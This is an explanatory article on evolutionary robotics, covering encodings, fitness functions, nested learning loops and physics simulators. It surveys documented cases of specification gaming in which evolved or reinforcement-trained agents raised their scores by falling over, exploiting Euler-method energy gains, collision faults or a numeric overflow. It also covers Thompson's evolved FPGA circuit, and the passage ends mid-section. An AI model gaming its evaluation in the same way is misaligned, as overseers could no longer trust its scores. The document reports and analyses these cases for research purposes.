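# Robots whose bodies and controllers are designed by evolution and AI, and how far such designs can be trusted

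## How a computer designs a robot's body and its controller

In evolutionary robotics, a computer program does some of the design work that an engineer would otherwise do. The program generates many candidate designs, scores each one on a task, and makes new candidates from the best. Hart and Le Goff, in *Artificial evolution of robot bodies and control*, trace the idea to Alan Turing, who described a method of this kind in 1950, and to German engineers who used it in the 1960s to tune a hinged plate and later a nozzle. Researchers applied it to robots afterwards. A robot's body, or morphology, is its parts, their shapes and materials, and how they join. Its controller is the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Optimising both together is called co-design. Li, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of frameworks that combine evolution and learning to design robots*,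 credit Karl Sims with the first work that evolved both together, in 1994.

Engineers normally design a robot's body and its controller separately. *On the use of simulation in robotics* (Choi, Crump and colleagues, 2020) describes two slow stages: mechanical design, which produces a machine physically able to do certain tasks, and control design, which gives it the means to carry them out. In both stages, the team repeatedly builds, tests and improves prototypes until one is acceptable. Engineers also divide a machine into parts, such as a leg, a gearbox and a battery pack, and restrict how the parts interact so that a new gearbox does not affect the battery. They also reuse forms that already work. These habits produce machines that people can analyse, repair and explain, but they also rule out most possible designs before anyone has tried them.

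The usual order also has a drawback, because a team that draws the body first and then optimises only the controller may leave nearly all the coordination to the controller, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents*. When a search makes some of the choices, the design depends less on these habits. A search favours separable parts or familiar shapes only if somebody builds that in, so the result may be a machine whose parts work only in combination and which nobody fully understands.

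### The evolutionary algorithm

The evolutionary algorithm is the oldest kind of search in this field and is still common. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) reduces it to replication, variation and selection. For a robot, the steps are as follows.

1. Encode: write each candidate as a list of numbers or symbols. This description is the genotype.
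2. Build: make the machine that the genotype describes, in a simulator or in a workshop. The machine is the phenotype.
3. Score: run the machine on the task and compute one number from what it did. The formula for that number is the fitness function.
4. Select: keep the genotypes with the best scores and drop the rest.
5. Mutate: fill the empty places with copies of the survivors, each with small random changes. Many algorithms also mix the genotypes of two parents.
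6. Repeat from step 2.

Lehman and colleagues suggest an intuitive fitness function for a legged robot, which is how far it walks before it falls. The search has no other information about what the experimenter wants. If a design can raise the score without doing what the experimenter wanted, the fitness function is misspecified, and the search will tend to find such designs.

An invented example illustrates the loop. Each walker's genotype contains two numbers. Leg length L, in centimetres, belongs to the body, and step rate f, in steps per second, belongs to the controller. Suppose each step carries the walker forward by half a leg length. Its fitness is the distance it covers in a 10-second trial, which is 10 × f × L/2, or 5Lf, centimetres. Suppose too that swinging long legs fast throws the walker off balance, so that any walker with L × f² above 80 falls at the first step and scores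 zero.

| Generation | Walker | L (cm) | f (steps/s) | L × f² | Distance (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 1.0 | 10 | 50 |
| 1 | B | 20 | 1.5 | 45 | 150 |
| 1 | C | 16 | 2.0 | 64 | 160 |
| 1 | D | 30 | 2.0 | 120 | 0 (falls) |
| 2 | B | 20 | 1.5 | 45 | 150 |
| 2 | C | 16 | 2.0 | 64 | 160 |
| 2 | E, copy of B with a longer leg | 26 | 1.5 | 58.5 | 195 |
| 2 | F, copy of C with a faster step | 16 | 2.4 | 92.2 | 0 (falls) |

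After the first generation, the program keeps B and C, discards A and D, and adds one mutated copy of each survivor. By chance, the mutation improves the copy of B, called E, and ruins the copy of C. A third generation would start from E and C. The best distance has risen from 160 to 195 centimetres, although the program contains no theory of walking.

### Encoding

The search can find only bodies that its encoding can describe. It will never produce a walker with an extra leg or a wheel, however long it runs, because the genotype cannot represent either.

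Wang and colleagues give a slightly richer example, a simulated two-legged walker whose legs have two segments each. Its genotype holds eight numbers, the width and height of every segment, and each must stay within 75% of the size in the original design. The walker can therefore have thick thighs and short shins, but not a third leg. This is a direct encoding, meaning that the genotype lists the properties of the body one by one. Direct encodings can be more flexible than this. Hart and Le Goff describe modular robots whose genotype is a tree. Each node names a module and the place where it attaches, so a mutation can add or delete a limb.

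An indirect or generative encoding holds instructions for producing a body. Li and colleagues used a small neural network as the encoding. They divided space into small cubes and gave the network each cube's position and distance from the centre. The network's six outputs determined whether the cube held skeleton, which component (wheel, sensor, joint or caster) went there, and which way the component faced. One mutation to such a network can alter the whole body, and these networks readily produce repeated structures, such as several identical limbs.

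Researchers have not settled which kind of encoding is better. In one comparison that Hart and Le Goff report, a direct tree encoding and a set of growth rules produced the best-performing modular robots for a fixed amount of computing, while a pattern-producing network kept the population most varied. The two surveys also differ on how mutation affects indirect encodings, though each description probably fits some of them. Wang and colleagues write that indirect encodings typically make scores change more smoothly from one design to the next, but Hart and Le Goff warn that a small change in the genotype can cause a large change in the machine.

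The manufacturing method further limits which bodies a computer can design. Li and colleagues wanted bodies that a 3D printer and a robot arm could make, so their program altered skeletons with unprintable overhangs and removed any component that the arm could not reach. They also capped the main skeleton at 23 centimetres a side.

### Controllers and reinforcement learning

The simplest controllers are open-loop, meaning they play back a fixed pattern, such as a sine wave for each motor, without using sensors. That can be enough on a flat floor, but an open-loop robot cannot correct a stumble. A closed-loop controller continuously adjusts its commands in response to sensor readings. *SleepWalking* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical modern closed-loop controller for a legged robot that walks without cameras. It is a neural network, in effect a long formula with many adjustable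 numbers called weights. The inputs include how fast the body is turning, which way gravity points, the commanded speed, the angle and speed of every joint, and the network's own previous output. The output is a target for every joint, which a simple feedback rule converts into torque.

Nobody can set that many weights by hand, so reinforcement learning sets them by trial and error. The robot, nearly always a simulated one, tries actions, and a formula assigns a reward to what happens at each moment. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Pan and colleagues' formula rewards following the commanded speed, heavily penalizes trials that end early, and lightly penalizes high torque and abrupt motion. Like a fitness function, a reward formula may reward something nobody wanted.

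The method is now fast enough that Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained walking controllers in that time on a single graphics card by simulating thousands of copies of the robot in parallel. Their reward had fewer than ten terms, where twenty or more had been common. They also ran controllers from this work on two real humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. People had already designed both bodies, so learning produced only the controllers.

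### Two loops

Walker D in the table had the longest legs of its generation but scored nothing because it stepped twice a second. At 1.5 steps a second, the same body would have covered 225 centimetres, farther than any walker in either generation, but the search discarded it because of its controller.

This problem is worse in real searches. A controller that suited the parent may work badly in the child, or not at all if the child has a different number of sensors. New bodies then score poorly, and the population settles early on a few old ones. Hart and Le Goff cite an experiment in which the search converged on 13 of 1,024 possible body types.

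A common remedy is to nest one search inside another. The outer loop changes bodies. For each body, an inner loop trains a controller, and the body receives the score that it reaches with its trained controller. Wang and colleagues write ω for a body, π for a controller and R for the score. In a lightly adapted form of their notation, the problem is to find

ω* = argmax over ω of R(π*(ω), ω), where π*(ω) = argmax over π of R(π, ω).

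The computer finds the best controller for each body, then picks the body that scores highest with its own controller. If the inner loop tries four step rates (1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5) on each of the first four walkers, D now scores 225, B 200, C 160 and A 125. D, which previously came last, now ranks first. This takes sixteen trials instead of four.

A full-scale run requires many simulated trials. Li and colleagues placed simulated robots in an arena two metres square and scored them by 1 − d/D, where d is the robot's final distance from a target and D is its starting distance. A robot that ended farther away than it began scored zero. They used 50 bodies per generation for 10 generations, and for each body the inner loop ran 25 controllers through 10 rounds of improvement. That makes 125,000 trials, plus 500 for the outer loop. Each trial lasted up to 30 simulated seconds, so one run could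 take 43 days at real-world speed. They repeated each main experiment 20 times.

The inner loop can start from the parent's controller or from scratch. In Li and colleagues' experiments, learning improved on plain evolution only when the child inherited what the parent had learned. Starting from scratch is still easier in practice, because it works with almost any learning algorithm and doesn't require working out how to fit an old controller to a new body.

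### What the simulator does

Building every candidate robot would make such a search even slower. Printing one robot's skeleton and attaching its wheels and sensors can take up to six hours, according to Hart and Le Goff. At six hours each, 500 bodies would take 125 days of nonstop work to build, not counting the trials. Researchers therefore usually score designs in a physics simulator, a program that computes how a robot would move.

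A simulator cuts time into short steps. It stores the position and velocity of every part, and at each step it works out where they will be a moment later. The developers of MuJoCo, a widely used simulator, list 25 operations for one step in MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of the manual. In outline, the program finds which objects are touching, adds up the forces it already knows, such as gravity, springs and motors, and then solves for the contact forces, which stop a foot from sinking into the floor and let it grip or slide. The equation is Newton's second law for a jointed body:

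M a = τ + Jᵀf − c

M stands for the masses and inertias, a for the accelerations, τ for motor and other applied forces, Jᵀf for the effect of the contact forces on the joints, and c for gravity and the effects of rotation. Once the program has computed a, it advances the simulation by a time step of length h. In the simplest scheme, the new velocity is v + ha and the new position is q + hv. According to MuJoCo's *Simulation*, the program can call the controller within the step, after computing the contacts and just before it needs the motor commands.

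The hard part of simulating a robot is contact. Mainstream robot simulators share much the same stages, and *ComFree-Sim* (2026) traces many of their differences in realism, stability and speed to how each one resolves contact. MuJoCo's developers describe their own contact model and its main rival as two different approximations to physical reality. The length of the simulator's time step also matters. With a step of a hundredth of a second, an object moving at 2 metres a second travels 2 centimetres between checks and can pass through a plate 1 centimetre thick. *CENIC* (2025) lists this fault, along with rattling and unstable contact forces, among the difficulties of fixed-step methods. Shorter steps help but need more computing time, and training a controller can already take billions of calls to the simulator, according to *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023).

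Researchers put up with these errors because simulation is fast, cheap and safe. Choi and colleagues note that a new version of a rover's suspension may require changing only a few numbers in a simulator file. No prototype breaks, nobody gets hurt, and a Mars rover can be tested in simulated Martian conditions that no workshop offers. Choi and colleagues still consider physical tests mandatory before deployment. A design may score well because of an error in the simulated physics (a simulator exploit), and even a design that exploits no such error usually performs somewhat differently once built (the reality gap).

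### Five questions

No search starts from nothing. In Li and colleagues' system, people chose the wheels, sensors and joints, the size limit, the arena and the scoring formula, while the search chose the skeleton, the placement of the components and the weights of the controller. Credit for the result, and trust in it, depend on where that line runs. Five questions make it possible to compare machines as unlike as a radio antenna and a clump of frog cells:

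1. What did people fix in advance? This covers the available parts and materials, the encoding and the fitness function.
2. What was the algorithm free to change: the body, the controller, or both?
3. Where did the scores come from, a simulator or real hardware?
4. What did anyone build, and what did they measure on it? A video of a simulated robot does not count as a measurement of a machine.
5. Where did it fail, and was the fault in the physics, the score, the manufacture or the design itself?

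## Karl Sims's virtual creatures and the errors they found in simulated physics

*Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), a film of about four minutes, showed animals made of blocks swimming, jumping, following a light and fighting over a green cube. A program had evolved both their bodies and their controllers in a simulated physical world. The program ran on a parallel supercomputer from Thinking Machines, the company where Sims worked. During evolution, some creatures scored well by falling over, and others by drawing energy from errors in the simulated physics.

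### Blocks, joints and neurons

Sims's genotype is a directed graph, a set of nodes connected by arrows. Each node specifies a rigid block's dimensions, the joint that attaches it to its parent, how far that joint can turn, and how many times the block may repeat. Each arrow specifies the place, angle and scale at which the next block attaches, and can also mirror that block. To build the body, the program starts at a root node and follows the arrows, adding a block each time it reaches a node.

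Arrows can loop back to the node they came from, which makes the description compact. Suppose a "segment" node has an arrow to itself with a limit of four repeats, plus two arrows to a "leg" node, one of them mirrored. From this two-node genotype, the program grows a chain of four segments with eight legs. All eight legs come from the same node, so a single mutation to that node reshapes all of them.

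The controller is part of the same graph. Every node holds a small circuit of sensors, neurons and motor outputs, and the program copies this circuit whenever it copies a block, so each of the eight legs gets its own. Each neuron applies one of 23 functions, including sums, products, comparisons, memory and two kinds of oscillator. Neighbouring blocks can exchange signals, and extra neurons outside the blocks can coordinate the whole body.

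Sims limited the creatures to rectangular blocks, seven types of joint, and sensors for joint angle, touch and the direction of a light. He also capped the number of blocks and set each joint's maximum strength according to the cross-section of the blocks it connected. The search could change everything else about the creatures, but Sims chose the worlds and the scoring formulas.

| Task | Simulated world | Score |
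|---|---|---|
| Swimming | No gravity, drag on every moving surface | Speed of the centre of mass, with extra weight on the last part of the trial |
| Walking | Gravity and a floor with friction | Horizontal speed |
| Jumping | Gravity and a floor with friction | Greatest height of the creature's lowest part |
| Following | Water or land, with a light | Average speed toward the light over several trials |

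A population typically had 300 creatures. The top fifth survived each generation, and the fittest of them left the most offspring. Of the offspring, 40% came from one parent by mutation, 30% from a mixture of two parents' nodes, and 30% from grafting part of one parent's graph onto another's. A run of 100 generations took about three hours on 32 processors.

Separate runs produced very different creatures. The swimmers included simple tail-waggers and paddlers, creatures with pairs of matching flippers, and long snakes that swam in waves. On land, some crawled like inchworms, some hopped, and some rocked themselves forward by wagging a limb in the air. The creatures evolved to follow a light were less reliable, and a few failed to turn when the light was at certain angles. Sims admitted that an evolved controller could be hard to understand and that parts of it might do nothing.

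Every score came from the simulator, and Sims built none of the creatures physically. He suggested that future work restrict the genotype to bodies that people could build as real robots.

### Scores that rewarded the wrong thing

Lehman and colleagues report that when Sims first tried to evolve walking, he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snakelike crawling, but got tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some of which somersaulted to keep moving. A pole 4 metres tall moves its centre of mass 2 metres sideways by falling, without any controller.

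The simulated physics was correct, since a real pole falls in the same way, but the score counted energy that the creature had at the start because of its height. Sims fixed this by first running the simulation with the muscles off and no friction until the centre of mass stopped sinking, and only then beginning the trial. He also prevented creatures from winning by falling in the contests over the cube. Each creature started behind a slanting plane, so a taller creature had to stand farther back and could not simply fall onto the cube.

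Peter Krcah, at Charles University in Prague, ran into the problem twice when he bred creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most of the results were real jumpers, about 15 centimetres tall, that rose about 7 centimetres off the ground, but occasionally a creature scored well by being a motionless tower. Krcah then rewarded the distance between the ground and the block that had been lowest at the start. Some scores rose nearly tenfold because long thin poles with a few heavy blocks on top kicked off and fell head first, swinging the foot of the pole high into the air. Sims had used the height of a jumper's lowest part. If the program recalculates at every moment which part is lowest, the pole gains almost nothing, because its head is near the floor when its foot is high.

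Taylor and Massey, in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, describe a re-implementation of Sims's system on ordinary PCs with a commercial physics engine. They too found the score "surprisingly difficult to get right". When they scored swimmers by how far their centre of mass had moved, they often got creatures that pushed off once and then drifted to a halt. Such a creature beats its mostly useless rivals in the first few generations and its descendants fill the population, but small mutations may be unable to turn its single push into repeated strokes. Giving extra weight to movement at the end of the trial, as Sims had done, helped somewhat, though populations still got stuck. Other creatures started folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which moved the centre of mass without any swimming.

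Taylor and Massey thought a careful enough formula could presumably rule out every such trick. But they had wanted to describe a behaviour in general terms and let the program do the rest, and if people have to add a clause against each known trick, they are doing much of the design work again. Simple formulas sometimes worked, so Taylor and Massey considered their aim partly met.

### Free energy from Euler's method

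Lehman and colleagues report that the physics simulator in Sims's swimming experiments first used Euler's method, the simplest way to advance a simulation by one time step. This worked well for ordinary motion, but with fast motion the errors built up, and some creatures reached impossible speeds through the water by twitching small parts of their bodies.

A simple model shows where the energy comes from. Take a limb that swings about a rest position like a weight on a spring, without friction. Its acceleration is −ω²x, where x is the displacement and ω measures how fast the limb swings, in radians per second. In real physics its energy per unit of mass, E = ½v² + ½ω²x², never changes. Euler's method gives

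new v = v − hω²x

new x = x + hv

Put these into the formula for the energy, and the terms containing x times v cancel. What remains is

new E = (1 + ω²h²) × E

The added term is a square, so it is never negative. Every step creates a little energy from nothing, no matter how the limb is moving.

If each step is a hundredth of a second, a limb that swings about three times a second has ω = 20 and ωh = 0.2, so each step multiplies its energy by 1.04. After one simulated second, or 100 steps, the energy has grown by a factor of 1.04¹⁰⁰, which is about 50. A limb swinging at a quarter of that rate gains only 28% in the same time, while one swinging at twice the original rate multiplies its energy by about 2.8 million. Drag and muscle forces make a real simulation more complicated, but the model explains why calm movement could look right while twitching gave such a large advantage. Small parts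 were probably best suited to twitching, because under Sims's rule strength grew with area and mass with volume, so a small block was strong for its weight and could shake quickly.

Shortening the step reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. If h is halved, the fast limb still gains about sevenfold in a second. Changing the method works better. Computing the new position from the new velocity instead of the old one is enough to stop this steady growth in the spring model, as long as ωh stays below 2. Sims's published system used a more elaborate method, which estimates its error at each step and adjusts the step length accordingly.

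### Collisions, coarse steps and a number too large to store

Sims's jumpers evolved to exploit a different error, in the code for collisions. When a creature knocked the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, the error threw it into the air. Sims fixed this too, and the creatures that evolved afterwards moved in physically possible ways.

Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots made of many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator set the length of its time step by the number of cells, on the assumption that larger bodies were less stable and needed shorter steps. The population evolved toward bodies with only a few cells, which were simulated with long steps. The bottom cells sank into the ground between steps, before the program could detect a collision. The program then pushed them out, adding energy that the robots' muscles had not supplied.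 The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor.

The programmers had unintentionally let the genotype control the accuracy of the physics. A mutation that removed cells made the simulation less accurate, which gave the creature a higher score. Cheney's team raised the minimum size of a creature, added damping where it touched the ground, and changed the calculation of the time step.

In a 1997 case, Robert Feldt evolved only control software, not a body. The software operated the brakes that stop an aircraft when its hook catches a cable on a carrier's deck. It had to stop the plane quickly without putting too much force on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no mistake in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. Computers store many numbers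 in a fixed amount of space, and a number too large for its space can roll over to zero. In a 16-bit counter, for example, 65,535 plus 1 is 0. The evolved software braked so violently that the force overflowed, so the simulator recorded it as zero and gave a perfect score to a landing that would have been disastrous.

Taylor and Massey had a cruder version of this problem. Some of their creatures moved too violently for the physics engine, which ran in steps of a twentieth of a second, and numerical errors built up until the body parts flew off in random directions. They made the program count the engine's warnings and abandon any creature that caused too many. Tom Ray, who used the same engine and chose parents by eye, instead bred from creatures that flew apart and pulled themselves together again, because he liked them.

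### Telling a trick from a good idea

These cases fall into three groups. A design is a simulator exploit if a real machine built to the same design would not do what the simulated one did. If the real machine would do the same but the experimenter did not want that behaviour, the fitness function was misspecified. If the experimenter did want it, the design is a valid surprise, however odd it looks.

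Lehman and colleagues' best example of a valid surprise is a robot that walked on its elbows. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could cope with a broken leg, so they first used a simulator to collect a wide range of gaits. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps a grid of designs instead of a single winner. The grid had six dimensions, one for the fraction of time each foot touched the ground, and each cell held the fastest gait found for that combination. One cell was for gaits in which no foot ever touched the ground, and the team assumed it would stay empty. The algorithm filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. The score excluded the first few tenths of a second, so the flip did not count.

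The case for calling that gait valid is that it doesn't depend on any known fault in the physics, and that the team had asked for as many different ways of walking as possible. It is still a simulated gait, so any answer about a real machine is a judgement that could be wrong.

| Case | What raised the score | Would a built machine do the same? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's tall walkers | Falling over | Yes | Misspecified fitness |
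| Krcah's towers and poles | Standing tall, or swinging the foot up | Yes | Misspecified fitness |
| Taylor and Massey's swimmers | One push, or unfolding | Yes | Misspecified fitness |
| Sims's twitching swimmers | Energy from Euler's method | No | Simulator exploit |
| Sims's colliding jumpers | A fault in the collision code | No | Simulator exploit |
| Cheney's vibrating robots | A push out of the ground after a long time step | No | Simulator exploit |
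| Feldt's aircraft brake | A force too large to store | No | Simulator exploit |
| Cully's elbow-walker | An unexpected gait | Probably | Valid surprise |

The right response to an unexpected design depends on its cause. If the score was misspecified, its formula needs changing, and if the design exploits an error in the simulator, the simulated physics needs to be more accurate. A valid but surprising design needs no fix, and an engineer who changes the system to prevent it loses a result.

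Which kind a result belongs to can depend on what people wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to Lehman and colleagues' collection, describes a case similar to the elbow-walker. Sumeet Batra and colleagues were looking for varied gaits in a simulated humanoid, and they removed the usual rule that ends a trial when the torso drops too low. The humanoid fell over at once and pushed itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands up, so that its feet hardly touched the ground. Dharna and colleagues class this as a weakness in the environment and liken it to the elbow-walker, which they also call an exploit. By the two questions above it is a valid surprise, since Batra's team wanted variety. If they had wanted an upright walking robot, the same gait would have shown that the score or the rules had left something out.

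Lehman and colleagues also describe an experiment in which evolution worked around a simulator bug without relying on false physics. In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to make a simulated robot arm reach for a target, and found that evolution suddenly took five times as long. A change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. The evolved controllers compensated by moving the elbow slowly away from the target and then whipping it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot.

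### Why selection favours errors

An engineer could use Sims's first simulator for a long time without noticing that Euler's method creates energy, but the evolved swimmers depended on this error within one experiment. Picking a winner from a large number of candidates is enough to explain the difference, without any cunning.

Write a design's score as

score = merit + simulation error

where merit is the score that a perfect simulator would give. Suppose that, across all the designs, merit and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. The winning design therefore scores about 3.85 × 1.41, or 5.4 units above average. Merit and error contribute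 equally to the spread of the scores, so on average they contribute equally to the winner's lead, 2.7 units each.

So half of the winner's advantage is error, even though the average error across all the designs is zero. The best design by merit stands about 3.85 units above average, but the search has probably selected a worse one with a more favorable error. Testing more designs does not correct this, because merit and error in the winning design grow together. The winner's error would average about 1.1 units with ten designs, and it averages 2.7 with 10,000. A more accurate simulator helps. If the errors vary half as much as the merit, they make up a fifth of the winner's lead.

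Bugs like Feldt's overflow are rare but enormous, which makes them worse than errors that follow a bell curve. Suppose one design in 1,000 also triggers a bug worth 20 units. Among 10,000 designs, about ten will trigger it, and one of those will almost certainly win, with a score about 22 units above average, of which only about 1 is merit. An engineer who tries 100 designs has a 90% chance of never meeting the bug, and may reasonably conclude that the simulator is sound. Statisticians call distributions with unusually frequent extreme values heavy-tailed. If the errors are heavy-tailed and merit is not, the winner's expected merit falls back toward the average as the search grows, and in the limit the search selects for error alone.

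Evolution makes the problem still worse because each design descends from earlier ones. Once a creature exploits a bug, its offspring fill the next generation, and mutation and selection tune them to exploit it better. If the bug is removed, selection favors designs that exploit the next error. William Punch encountered this when he worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The program put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed their model to forbid that, but the next search broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

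The calculation also suggests that a score far above all the others is a warning sign, because a large error is most likely to appear there, although a breakthrough would too. Feldt became suspicious because his results were too good and came too early, and Krcah's tenfold jump was another such case. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to watch their simulated designs regularly. This would expose a falling pole immediately, but a modest gain from a small error might look natural.

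### How common the problem is, and whether it persists

The anecdotes are good evidence that exploits happen, but a poor guide to how often. Lehman and colleagues sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they describe as a "greatest hits" collection. People don't submit reports of runs in which nothing odd happened, so the collection can't be used to calculate a rate. Some of the stories were also more than twenty years old when published.

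Another bias works in the opposite direction. Lehman and colleagues point out that scientific papers usually report the final successful experiment and leave out earlier failures, so the published record probably understates the problem. Sims's 1994 description of the system supports his part of the story. In it, he explains the precaution against falling creatures and warns that evolution will inevitably find energy leaks and even rounding errors. He also points to outtakes that show creatures cheating in unexpected ways. Taylor and Massey, working with different software, similarly wrote that evolutionary algorithms will almost inevitably encounter a physics engine's weaknesses.

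Simulators have improved a great deal since then, but they still make errors when objects touch. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Bowen Baker and colleagues trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and the seekers could not use it. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, which was possible because the simulation let agents apply a force to themselves even when they were not on the ground. Reinforcement learning produced both tricks, so the problem is not limited to evolution.

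The best-measured recent fault is in PhysX, a widely used physics engine from Nvidia. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined simulated tasks in which a learned controller puts an object into a container. In one trial, a robot placed a can in a basket and let go. The can's speed then jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres a second in a single time step, although the robot was not touching it, and the can flew out of the basket.

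Zhou and colleagues traced the cause to a fixed threshold in the collision code. When calculating distances, the engine treated any triangle smaller than about 1.7 square centimetres as having no area, and small pieces of a thin basket wall fell below that limit. The engine then reported that the can and the wall overlapped, typically by 21.5 millimetres, when they were not touching. It removed the whole overlap within one 4-millisecond step, which for 21.5 millimetres required a speed of about 5.4 metres a second. When the team used the much smaller threshold from a later version of PhysX, all 20 of the false contacts they rechecked disappeared, and the four real ones remained.

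This is similar to the fault that launched Sims's jumpers and shook Cheney's soft robots. The engine corrects a bad contact with a push that adds energy from no physical source. The controllers here had not learned to exploit the fault, and it mostly hurt their results. On the five tasks where it was most common, 40 of one controller's 44 failures included such an ejection. A search for the best throwing machine, scored in the same engine, would probably converge on thin-walled baskets because the ejections would raise their scores.

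The engine's settings matter as much as its code. Zhou and colleagues placed the can at 300 resting positions in the basket, with no robot present. PhysX, with the benchmark's settings, threw the can out in 91% of them. MuJoCo, which corrects overlaps over several steps, threw it out in 5% with its default settings and in 42% when the team made it correct overlaps faster. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that the time step, the collision shapes and the solver's tolerances determine which of these errors a learning algorithm can find.

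None of this shows how often designs exploit simulator errors in today's body-evolving systems. Zhou and colleagues measured how often a fault spoiled a trial, not how often a search would come to depend on it. Researchers still build in guards against Sims's twitchers. *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential* (2025) describes experiments with soft robots in a two-dimensional simulator, where the controller may issue a new command only every fifth time step to prevent high-frequency motion. A back-and-forth command therefore takes at least ten steps. This limits one known way of gaining free energy, but it also rules out some fast movements that a real robot could make. A more drastic remedy is to drop the simulator and score every design on the physical device, as Adrian Thompson did with a circuit he evolved on a real chip.

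## Adrian Thompson's circuit, evolved on a real chip

Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to rewire a real chip and scored each candidate circuit by measuring its output voltage. The circuit described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) distinguishes a low tone from a high one with very few components, and Thompson could explain only part of how it works. The circuit didn't control a robot, but robot controllers also run on hardware, and Thompson had already evolved one for a real robot in a similar way.

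### The chip and the task

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip that software can rewire after it leaves the factory. It contains a grid of cells, and the bits in an on-chip memory set what each cell computes and which neighbours supply its inputs. Writing new bits into that memory produces a physically different circuit. Thompson used a test version of the Xilinx XC6216, which has 64 rows of 64 cells. Each cell can compute any logical function of two inputs, such as AND or OR, and can also pass signals straight through to a neighbour. No setting of the bits can damage this chip, so the search could try any of them.

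Thompson confined the search to a corner of 10 by 10 cells and fixed the points where the signal entered and left. He left the chip's longer wires unused, so cells could connect only to their immediate neighbours. The search controlled everything else in the corner, which came to 18 bits per cell. The total of 1,800 bits allows about 10⁵⁴² different settings.

The input was a square wave, a voltage that switches back and forth between high and low, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. The circuit had to output a steady 5 volts for one frequency and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally make this task trivial by timing the wave against a clock or filtering it with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower wave lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Passing the signal through a long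 chain of cells could not delay it enough, because a delay of 50 microseconds, half a cycle of the faster wave, would take at least 10,000 cells, and the whole chip has 4,096. Many people told Thompson that the task was impossible.

### The search

The algorithm started from 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. In each generation, it copied the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank. On average, the top string would have twice as many offspring as the middle one. The algorithm mixed two parents' strings 70% of the time and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string.

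To score a string, the computer loaded it onto the chip and played ten half-second tones in random order, five at 1 kHz and five at 10 kHz. A small analogue circuit added up the output voltage over each tone. The fitness was the difference between the average outputs for the two frequencies, regardless of which was higher.

Thompson had to adjust this score. A circuit that only copies its input to its output is useless and should score zero, because a square wave is high half the time at any frequency. But small errors in the voltage measurement gave such circuits slightly more than zero, and the search got stuck on them. Thompson therefore scaled the two sums so that copying the input scored zero. He had also tried a cruder score, which checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and 1. Those runs failed, and he stresses that the score has to reward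 very small improvements.

Each test took about five seconds. Testing 50 circuits in each of 5,000 generations required 250,000 tests, which would take a little over 14 days. The whole experiment took two to three weeks.

The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one basically copied the input. By generation 1,100, the output stayed almost perfectly high only for the slow tone, but later circuits lost this behaviour and produced waveforms that Thompson says would look absurd to a digital designer. By around generation 2,800, the output was high for the fast tone instead. Rare unwanted spikes disappeared by about generation 4,100, and nothing visible changed after that.

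### The cells that mattered

The final circuit is a tangle of feedback loops with no separate modules. To simplify it, Thompson first traced every wire that could lead to the output, which eliminated about half of the cells and connections. Then a program picked cells at random and froze each one at a constant value, leaving it frozen if the score did not fall. Some cells had too slight an influence for the program to detect, so Thompson also watched an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. He was left with 32 cells that affected how the circuit performed.

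Some of those 32 cells had no wired path to the output, yet freezing them harmed the circuit. Freezing one of the unconnected cells in the top left corner did only slight damage, such as stray pulses or a small delay when the tone changed. The result computed by another cell, at the bottom right, was not sent anywhere, but freezing it severely degraded the circuit. Two working connections also passed through that cell. Thompson thought the unconnected cells probably affected their immediate neighbours, either through the shared power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which in his paper.

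Later tests showed that whenever the input goes high, all activity in the circuit dies out within tens of nanoseconds. When the input drops again, perhaps half a millisecond later, the circuit takes only 200 nanoseconds to give an output that depends on how long the input was high. So something in the silicon changes with elapsed time while nothing is switching. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), describe it as a subtle analogue property, possibly parasitic capacitance, the small unintended storage of charge in wires and transistors. The wires whose delays matter most run beside the unconnected cells or across them, and altering those delays in a simulation had much the same effect as disturbing the cells. But neither simulations nor a copy of the circuit built from separate chips reproduced the timing mechanism.

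### How fragile the circuit was

The measurements in Thompson's paper show a less fragile circuit than the one in the common retelling, which worked only on that one chip, at one temperature, and stopped working if anyone disabled any of the unconnected cells.

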